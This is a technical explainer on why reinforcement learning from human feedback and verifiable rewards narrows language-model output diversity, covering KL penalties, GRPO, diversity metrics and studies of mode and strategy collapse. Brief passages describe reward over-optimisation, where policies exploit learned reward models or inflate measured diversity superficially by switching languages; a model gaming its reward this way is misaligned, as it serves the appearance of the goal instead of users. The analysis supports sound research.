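# Diversity-preserving policy updates in reinforcement learning from human feedback

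## How RLHF updates a language model and what diversity means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can write fluent text and follow an instruction, to move its answers towards those that people prefer. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. Few people could define a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most can pick the better of two. Researchers applied RLHF early on to control problems, and later to summarising text and following instructions. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI named it in the announcement of ChatGPT's release.

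RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) lists several earlier studies that found this loss of diversity, and *PRISM* (2026) describes it in later work, where answers become more helpful or more often correct but also more repetitive. Some of the loss is harmless, as when a model that used to give three different dates for the Battle of Hastings now gives only the correct one. The loss is harmful in diversity collapse, when the model concentrates on a few responses although others are as good. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses the common name "mode collapse" for this and attributes it to training on expected reward alone.

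A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy* and written π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. Training changes these probabilities, and the policy becomes less diverse when probability shifts to fewer responses or to responses that are more alike.

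### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of instructions and answers. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score responses. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model, now called the *policy*, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to raise its scores. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training procedure became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last stage.

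To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every response has a hidden strength r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of one point, the higher-scored response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of two points, 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The reward model learns by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, which pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one.

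Bradley–Terry assigns each response a single strength, which hides disagreement among judges that matters for diversity. Suppose judges choose answer A over answer B in 60% of comparisons. Bradley–Terry fits a gap of about 0.41 points between the two answers' scores, whether every judge leans slightly towards A or 60% of judges always want A and the other 40% always want B. In the second case, B is the right answer for a large minority, but the scores don't show this.

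### The objective and its penalty

The last stage looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of responses drawn from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model this stage starts from. Developers choose the penalty's weight β, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference in pursuit of reward. The exact maximiser is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters as results of too much optimisation.

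KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. The objective above uses the *reverse* KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref); the *forward* KL is KL(π_ref ‖ π). Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good answers 50% each, and training moves the policy to 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is then 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. At 99.99% and 0.01%, the reverse KL is only 0.69, while the forward KL is 3.91. If the second answer vanishes entirely, the reverse KL stops at 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) and the forward KL is infinite. The standard penalty for deleting half of the good answers is therefore finite and rather small.

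Reverse KL averages over responses that the current policy produces, so a response that the policy has stopped producing no longer contributes. It heavily penalizes placing probability on text that the reference policy would almost never write. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses and penalizes the current policy for losing them, which is why researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

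Even so, reverse KL is not simply hostile to variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an identity that splits the penalty in two:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y)

The *entropy* of the policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is highest when all responses are equally probable and zero when one response is certain. The penalty is therefore smaller when the policy spreads probability more evenly across responses, and when it stays on responses that the reference policy already favoured. Whether responses stay varied depends on how strong these two effects are relative to the reward.

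### One training step

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the optimiser that made RLHF standard. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists four models in that set-up: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a *critic*, which predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The critic has to be about as large as the policy and roughly doubles the memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, removes the critic. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others. Most of the methods for preserving diversity build on GRPO.

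The policy first generates G responses to one prompt, a *response group*. The reward model, or some other scorer, gives each response a reward rᵢ. Each reward then becomes an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the response did than its companions:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 has a mean reward of 0.25, so the successful response is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) or about 0.433, gives an advantage of +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Shen and colleagues use this formula. The code in Lambert's book uses the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, and gets +1.5 and −0.5. The ratio between the positive and negative advantages is the same in both, so the choice of formula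 only slightly changes the step size.

The optimiser now changes the probabilities. Every token of a response receives that response's advantage: a positive value makes the tokens more probable, a negative value less. For a rough idea of the size, imagine that only five responses to the prompt are possible, each at 20%, and that the group contained four of them. Let one step shift the log-probability of each sampled response by a tenth of its advantage, and then rescale so that everything adds up to 100%. The success rises to 23.7% and the three failures fall to 18.8% each. The fifth response, which was not in the sample, slips to 19.9%, and it does so even if it was just as correct as the winner. (In a real network responses share parameters, so a push on one usually moves its near relatives as well.)

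Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. GRPO inherits *clipping* from PPO. Once a token in a successful response has become, say, 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. The same applies to lowering the probability of tokens in failed responses. Clipping only has an effect when the optimiser takes several steps on the same batch of responses. Lambert notes that language-model developers often take just one, which leaves the KL penalty as the main limit. PPO usually subtracts that penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term.

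Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large advantage. A lone success in a group of sixteen responses has an advantage of +3.87, more than twice that of a lone success in a group of four. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert notes that this gives less weight to problems that only one sample solves, which may be the ones the model can learn the most from.

GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone. Rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1, whether the two successful responses are identical or entirely different solutions. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Standard GRPO has no term that rewards a response for differing from the others.

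### Human preferences and automatic checks

In RLHF the reward estimates what people like, whereas in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) it comes from an automatic check. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where the response must be judged for clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of the primes below 20, where a program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the check is a set of tests. A response gets 1 if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. Developers often use both kinds of reward on the same model. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, went through a preference stage and then a short RLVR stage, and DeepSeek R1 combined both rewards in its final round.

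A diversity method that works in mathematics may well not work for chat, even though GRPO accepts either kind of reward. A method that keeps the policy varied also makes it produce more unusual responses. If a reliable checker gives one of these a score of 1, it is a new correct answer, but a reward model may give a high score to a response that doesn't deserve it. Lambert calls this over-optimisation unavoidable with a learned reward, and describes models as robust to it in mathematics and code. He cites a 2022 experiment that split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy kept improving on the reward model used to train it, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains no longer carried over to the other reward model.

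Shen and colleagues point out that GRPO removes the scale of the reward when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a reward model gives four responses the scores 2.04, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00. The advantages are +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for the others, the same as a pass-or-fail check would produce for one right answer and three wrong ones. With the pass-or-fail check, GRPO is amplifying a real difference. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.04 means that judges would prefer the first response to each of the others only 51% of the time, so with a reward model GRPO may amplify noise.

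A check also counts all responses that pass as equally good. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so someone using a method that shares probability evenly among "the correct responses" must decide how close two scores have to be to count as equal.

Finally, variety serves different purposes in the two settings. In mathematics it is mostly a means of finding the answer, and there can be too much of it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of the KL penalty in RLVR on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. Reverse KL did better, according to the paper probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. That higher entropy might be useful in a model that suggests plots to novelists.

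*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested a reward for responses containing four-word sequences that no other response in the group contained. In chat tests judged by a language model, this reward did as well as the paper's own method, which rewards differences in meaning, but it scored well below that method on a test of semantic variety. The result did not transfer to competition mathematics, where the reward did worse than plain GRPO. There, the policy increased its measured diversity in superficial ways, such as switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

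### Three levels of diversity

The failure in mathematics came from rewarding one kind of variety in the hope of getting another. At least three kinds matter for RLHF.

*Variety of wording* means variation in vocabulary, phrasing, and sentence structure. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) calls this diversity of form and distinguishes it from diversity of content.

*Variety of meaning or approach* concerns what the response proposes or how it gets there. A model asked how to get a pay rise might suggest collecting salary data, seeking a rival offer or taking on new duties first. In mathematics, responses might reach the same answer by different routes. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this precise by grouping correct responses into *modes*, each a semantically distinct line of reasoning, and adding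 up the probabilities of the responses in each mode. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand phrasings of one proof therefore has only one mode.

*Variety of the preferences served* is the extent to which people who want different things can each find a response they would have chosen. The three suggestions about the pay rise differ in approach, but they might all assume a workplace where open bargaining is welcome, which would leave users in other workplaces without help. The preferences that go unserved can be political. *Beyond Reverse KL* cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models can express a limited range of political views after RLHF. In the extreme case, which researchers call preference collapse, responses that a minority prefers almost disappear.

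### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure of wording diversity is *distinct-n*, the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number. Papers compute it differently, so their scores are not interchangeable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) pools ten responses to a prompt before counting, so a phrase repeated across responses lowers the score. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) computes the ratio within each response and averages the results, and it compares responses with each other separately. With this within-response ratio, ten identical responses would score a perfect 1 as long as no n-gram was repeated within the response.

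Length distorts the ratio as well, because longer texts reuse common words. This matters here, since early RLHF tended to make answers longer. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) try to correct for it by dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the number one would expect from T random draws out of V possibilities:

EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ])

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) sets V to the size of the model's vocabulary, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* raises that size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and n = 2, the second definition makes V 2.5 billion. The expected number is then almost equal to T, so the correction has almost no effect.

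No refinement of this kind will detect the approach a response takes. In a small example that shows this, the question is "What is 18 × 5?" and each set contains two correct responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Different words / all words | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Halve eighteen, then append a zero | Take 50% of 18, times ten | 12 / 12 | 1 |
| Set B | Halve eighteen, then append a zero | Split 18, adding 50 and 40 | 12 / 12 | 2 |

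No word occurs twice in either set, so distinct-1 and distinct-2 are 1 for both, and EAD is also the same because the word counts are equal. A reward for distinct wording would therefore be the same for both sets, even though set B contains more methods. Both responses in set A halve the number and multiply by ten, while set B adds a second method, which breaks 18 into 10 and 8.

*Embedding distance* is meant to capture differences in meaning. An encoder, a separate neural network, turns each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the measure is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. A value near 0 means that the encoder places all the responses close together. The measure's usefulness depends on the encoder. For example, a general encoder may well place two proofs of one theorem close together even if their methods differ, because they share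 a topic and most of their terms. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that embedding dimensions have no readable meaning and that there are millions of embedding models to choose from, and it uses a suite of measures fixed in advance. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* adds a code-aware encoder for programming tasks to capture structural similarity that surface tokens do not show.

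Averaging over pairs can also obscure duplicates. Four responses made up of two unrelated answers, each appearing twice, have a mean distance of 0.67, the same as four different responses that all lie 0.67 apart. Measures built on the determinant of the similarity matrix, the table of all pairwise similarities, distinguish these cases.

*Token entropy* applies the entropy formula to the policy's probabilities for the next token and averages over positions. It adds almost no computation during training, because the probabilities are already available. (Some papers, including *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), apply the same formula to word frequencies in finished texts, which measures a different quantity.) However, token entropy treats choices of method and choices of wording alike. If the first token of a 500-token solution decides between two methods at even odds and everything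 after it is fixed, average entropy is only 0.0014 nats, although the policy uses both methods equally often. A policy that always uses one method but makes fifty even choices between two synonyms has fifty times the entropy over the same length.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response to a problem succeeds with probability p, and the samples are independent, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k becomes informative about diversity when averaged over many problems. For example, a policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 as one that solves every problem half of the time, 50%, but the first policy's pass@8 is still 50% while the second's is 99.6%. *PRISM* reports that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, as one would expect if the policy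 has stopped using approaches that occasionally worked.

On any one problem, though, pass@k depends only on p, so a policy with five correct methods gets the same value as a policy with one if they succeed equally often. *Denoising Time Matters* therefore discards wrong answers and measures the variety of reasoning paths among the rest. Pass@k also requires a notion of correctness, so it can't be used directly for most of the requests on which developers apply RLHF.

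None of these measures shows whether a set of responses suits people who disagree, because that depends on who those people are and what each of them would choose. The measures use only texts or probabilities, sometimes with a mark for correctness. To measure how well responses serve different people, researchers need preference data that record which judge made each comparison, and a reward model trained on pooled comparisons discards that information.

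## Why the standard update narrows the policy

### The measured loss

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured how RLHF affects output diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early and much-cited study. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example summaries, then with PPO against a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording (measured by expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) and in meaning (measured by embedding distance). A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or entail each other, hardly differed between the models.

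RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues tried best-of-16 sampling too, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across different posts, those summaries were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more so, on the measures of wording and meaning. The narrowing appeared only when PPO changed the policy, so the reward model's scores alone don't explain it.

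These results come from one task. On general instructions, the same measures showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers. The RLHF models performed better on both tasks in evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human judges.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracks the loss of diversity through each stage of a more recent training recipe. It compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, using 16 responses to each prompt. The Think training path starts with SFT on reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct path starts with SFT on data from a wider range of sources. Both continue with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and end with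 RLVR. A third path, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

| Path | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the variety was lost before reinforcement learning began. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after that model's SFT, and its broader data restored some variety. The reinforcement learning stage used automatic checks and no KL penalty, so these figures don't show what PPO with a reward model would have done. DPO is the closest of the three stages to RLHF because it learns from preferences, although some of the judgements came from language models rather than people.

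Part of the loss in variety comes from wrong answers disappearing. To separate this from real narrowing, the Olmo study measured variety again among correct responses only. Less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable formatting rules. This separation is impossible for stories, which have no correct answer. On creative writing prompts, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

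In RLVR, the loss of diversity also shows up in pass@k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Between epochs 5 and 20, the model's average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### The best policy under the objective

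One possible cause is the objective itself. If the policy that maximises it is narrow, then better optimisation only brings the model closer to a narrow policy. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution:

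π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and training on this objective means moving the model towards it.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to ask whether the best policy is diverse in the first place. They compare two responses under π*. Z cancels, which leaves

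log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

After the update, the ratio of two responses' probabilities depends on their ratio under the reference policy and on the difference in their rewards divided by β.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better response becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.05, the value in Kirk's experiments, it becomes only 7.4 times as likely. But scores from a reward model can easily differ by two points, which corresponds to an 88% preference for the better response, and at β = 0.05 that gap gives a factor of 2 × 10¹⁷.

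When the better of two responses is also rarer, β determines which is more probable after the update. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar response has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable only at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The familiar response is more probable above that value, and the better one is more probable below it. When many good responses differ in both reward and familiarity, usually no single β makes them all equally probable.

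If two responses have the same reward, the last term of the formula is zero and their ratio stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. This is the normal case in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a 1. Imagine a mathematics problem that the reference policy solves by method A 10% of the time and by method B 0.1% of the time, and otherwise gets wrong. With a small β, the best policy almost never makes an error. It uses A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. Method B is now ten times as common as before, but still a hundred times rarer than A. Lowering β further won't help B. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same holds for the forward KL penalty. (MARA and differential smoothing, two methods in a later section, correct the reward for how probable a response already is.)

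As long as β is positive and rewards are finite, the best policy can still produce every response that the reference policy could. This guarantee is very weak, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is possible but no user will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore call a policy "multimodal" only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. A policy that uses method B 1% of the time fails this test, although someone who samples several hundred solutions will probably find B among them.

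The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states that the objective causes diversity collapse by construction, regardless of the optimisation algorithm. This follows from the formula when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, collapse depends on the reference policy, because a policy that starts evenly spread over correct methods stays that way.

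The formula also doesn't explain why pass@256 fell in RLVR. Under the best policy, every correct response to a training problem is more probable than it was under the reference policy, so pass@k on that problem should rise for every k. If it falls, either training is not reaching the best policy or training on one problem is making the policy worse on others.

### When 60% prefer one answer

Under the standard objective, the best policy for human preferences can almost eliminate an answer that many people want, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) derive in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a drink and the two possible responses are coffee and tea. Suppose that 60% of people prefer coffee, that the reward model has learned this exactly, and that the reference policy suggests each drink half the time.

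A 60% preference means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and putting this into the ratio formula gives

π*(coffee) / π*(tea) = exp(0.41/β) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, so the policy suggests coffee 60% of the time, as people would. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the policy suggests tea less than 2% of the time. The table shows how often the policy suggests coffee at other values of β, and when only 51% of people prefer it.

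| β | 51% prefer coffee | 60% prefer coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | over 99.99% |

Without a KL penalty, a policy that only maximises reward always produces the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

Setting β to 1 reproduces people's preferences here only because the reference policy suggested both options equally often. If the reference policy had suggested coffee 80% of the time, the trained policy would suggest it 86% of the time. Starting from 20%, the trained policy would suggest coffee only 27% of the time, making the majority's choice the less common one. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even when the reward model represents preferences perfectly, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. Stopping training early doesn't either, because training still moves the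 policy toward the wrong distribution. The next section covers their remedy, preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty.

If each person asks once, the narrower policy does better on average. At β = 0.1 it suggests a person's preferred drink almost 60% of the time, while a policy that copies the 60/40 split does so 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This is why maximising expected reward leads to the narrower policy, and why it's not obvious that the policy should copy the split. But tea drinkers get their preferred suggestion less than 2% of the time instead of 40%, and asking again hardly helps. After four attempts, a tea drinker has a 7% chance of having seen tea from the narrower policy, compared with 87% from the 60/40 policy.

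### Self-reinforcing updates

Training can also narrow a policy when the objective doesn't require it. Suppose A and B are two correct responses, C is a wrong one, and GRPO draws the response group A, A, B, C. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and the failure has −1.73. Because A appears twice, the update pushes it up twice as hard as B. A is then more likely to be sampled in the next step and get the larger push again, even though B is equally good.

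*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this in a much simpler setting than language generation. The policy chooses from a fixed list of options. Several are equally good and give a reward of 1, and one is bad and gives 0. Each option i has an adjustable score θᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(θᵢ). There is no KL penalty. The theorem covers GRPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes a sampled option more probable in proportion to its reward. It states that if the step size η is small enough, then with probability 1 the policy converges to always choosing a single good option.

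The proof starts with the bad option, whose score can only fall, so that its probability goes to zero. Among the good options, the expected change in the score is larger for those that are already more probable. For REINFORCE, this change is

E[change in θᵢ] = η · pᵢ · (rᵢ − average reward)

If the good options A and B have probabilities of 50% and 30% and the bad option has 20%, the average reward is 0.8, and the update raises A's score by 0.10η on average and B's by 0.06η. Random sampling breaks any ties. According to the last part of the proof, the odds against the leading option shrink towards zero.

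As printed, this last part has a gap. Let u be the growth of the leader's advantage over a rival in one step. Dang and colleagues show that the average of exp(u) is above 1, but this doesn't imply that the average of exp(−u) is below 1, which is needed for the odds to shrink. The gap can probably be closed for GRPO, where the leader keeps gaining on average whenever an update takes place. It is more serious for REINFORCE, because as the bad option disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the expected change for every good option approaches zero. The leader then gains almost nothing on average, and further changes are mostly random.

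Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good options instead keep the relative probabilities they had at the start, which agrees with the formula for the best policy. Training therefore can't make the policy more varied among good options than the starting model was. In their experiments, averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint restored much of the variety that SFT had removed. GRPO then improved pass@1 with less data than when it started from the late checkpoint alone.

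Those experiments used RLVR on mathematics. When Dang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with PPO on school mathematics problems, pass@1 kept improving while pass@k for larger k sometimes fell, as expected from self-reinforcement. But the theorem describes the limit of training, and real training stops long before that. Olmo's RLVR stage also had no KL penalty, yet embedding distance changed by only a few percentage points.

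### Random drift

Sampling noise can reduce variety even when no response has a systematic advantage. A perfect update multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same number, so the balance among correct answers doesn't change. A real update relies on a small sample, which introduces errors. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies how these errors build up over many steps.

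A model that repeatedly trains on its own responses can lose diversity even if it treats all of them as equally good. The average update is zero, but individual updates are random. Suppose the model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and a random update takes it to either 60/40 or 40/60. The average over the two outcomes is still 50/50, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. The next update starts from the new split, and nothing pulls the model back to an even one. Biologists call a similar process genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a small population by chance, without being any better than its rivals.

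Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each step if the update contains some noise and the entropy curve is concave (arch-shaped) over the range the update covers. With only two responses and one adjustable score between them, the curve stops being concave once the probability of the more likely response passes about 82%. Individual steps can also raise entropy, for example when the model samples an unusual response and learns to repeat it.

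The theorem implies that expected entropy also falls when every response gets a reward of −1 instead of +1, because the average update is still zero and the noise remains. This is surprising, since common responses receive the most punishment, which ought to even out the probabilities. According to the paper, the entropy in this experiment drops in rare but large steps.

The proof covers training on the model's own equally rewarded responses. In RLVR and RLHF, random drift acts alongside directional updates, and Huang, Yan and colleagues present drift as only part of the explanation for collapse there.

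### Training on problems the model can already solve

If narrowing builds up with every update, it matters which updates are still useful. Chen and colleagues call an update *overtraining* when the problem it addresses can no longer add anything to the measure of interest. In their 20-epoch run, the success rate on training problems rose from 69% at epoch 5 to 77% at the end, while pass@1 on separate validation problems stayed at around 72%. By then, problems that the model solved in seven or eight out of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16% at the start. (GRPO would ignore the problems with eight successes, because all their advantages are zero.)

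An update stops being useful much sooner for pass@256. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. For k = 256, this multiplier falls from 256 at p = 0 to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Chen and colleagues conclude that once the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, training can no longer improve its pass@256 on that problem. Further updates can only concentrate probability on the solutions that the model already favours.

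This goes slightly too far, because one success in eight attempts doesn't mean that p is 1/8. When p = 0.005, about 4% of groups of eight responses still contain at least one success, and pass@256 is only 72%. A difficult training set may contain many such problems, and some of them will have had a success by chance. The argument is sound, though, for problems with several successes.

Chen and colleagues also tested this directly by training on only some of the problems, chosen by how many successes the model had. When they used only problems with no successes, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. When they used problems the model solved more often, pass@256 fell, and it fell further the higher the success rate. A later section explains how a model can learn from a response group with no successes. This result is stronger evidence than the drop over the epochs because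 it links the decline to particular updates.

Tracking individual problems showed that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems no longer were. A fall in average pass@256 can therefore hide gains on some problems. All of this work was in RLVR, and the saturation argument applies only to a pass-or-fail reward.

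### Strategy collapse

In the cases discussed so far, pass@1 held steady or rose as variety fell. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe a late stage of RLVR in which accuracy suddenly drops too. They saw this in models from the Qwen and Phi families with five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, a symmetric relative of KL. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies.

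They treat two responses as the same strategy if making one more probable also makes the other more probable, and if both react similarly to updates on other responses. This definition is meant to reflect that a network can't adjust each response separately. On a set of mathematics problems, the probabilities of responses that used the same recognisable method tended to rise and fall together, while responses that used different methods affected each other weakly or moved in opposite directions.

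Their main theorem states that, with high probability, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate nearly all of the policy's probability on one strategy per problem. It assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100% and that the policy generating the samples is refreshed at every step. The learning rate must also be far smaller than the clipping range, and 1 divided by the learning rate must be far larger than the number of tokens in a response but far smaller than the cube of that number. A learning rate of one in a million and responses of 4,000 tokens would qualify.

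Huang, Xu and Li's second theorem sets a minimum number of usable strategies that a model needs to reach a given accuracy. They combine the two theorems to argue that training keeps reducing the number of strategies until there are too few to support the model's accuracy, and performance breaks down. The evidence for the second half of this argument is weaker. They checked the minimum on models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of the models satisfied it. This is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that falling below the minimum causes accuracy to collapse.

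They also prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty can't always prevent concentration. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next one's by enough, relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy. This is consistent with the earlier result that equally rewarded responses keep their ratio, because that result lets the policy adjust each response separately, while this one requires all responses in a strategy to rise and fall together. Suppose one strategy succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%, and the reference policy uses both equally. Adjusting each response separately with a small β would remove the failures from both strategies and leave them at about 53% and 47%. If the responses in each strategy have to move together, the policy can only choose between average rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. At β = 0.1 this gives 73% and 27%, and at β = 0.001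 the weaker strategy effectively disappears.

Real networks are somewhere between these extremes. They can learn to avoid a specific mistake without giving up the method in which it occurred, but not perfectly. The closer a model is to the second extreme, the less protection equal rewards for correct answers provide.

The Olmo measurements don't settle whether strategies collapse this quickly in ordinary training. Embedding distance in the Think model rose slightly during RLVR, but the study removed the model's reasoning and compared only the final answers. The model could have lost ways of reasoning without reducing this distance.

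### From automatic checks to human feedback

The experiments on self-reinforcement, overtraining and strategy collapse all used automatic checks to assign rewards, so their relevance to RLHF is still an inference. The same basic loop should occur in RLHF because, whatever the source of the reward, a policy learns more often from the responses it produces more often, and a small sample gives a noisy update.

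A reward model could make this narrowing worse in GRPO. With an automatic check, the policy stops learning from a prompt once every response to it is correct, because the responses all get the same score. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so the policy keeps changing even on prompts it already handles well, often only because of noise in the scores.

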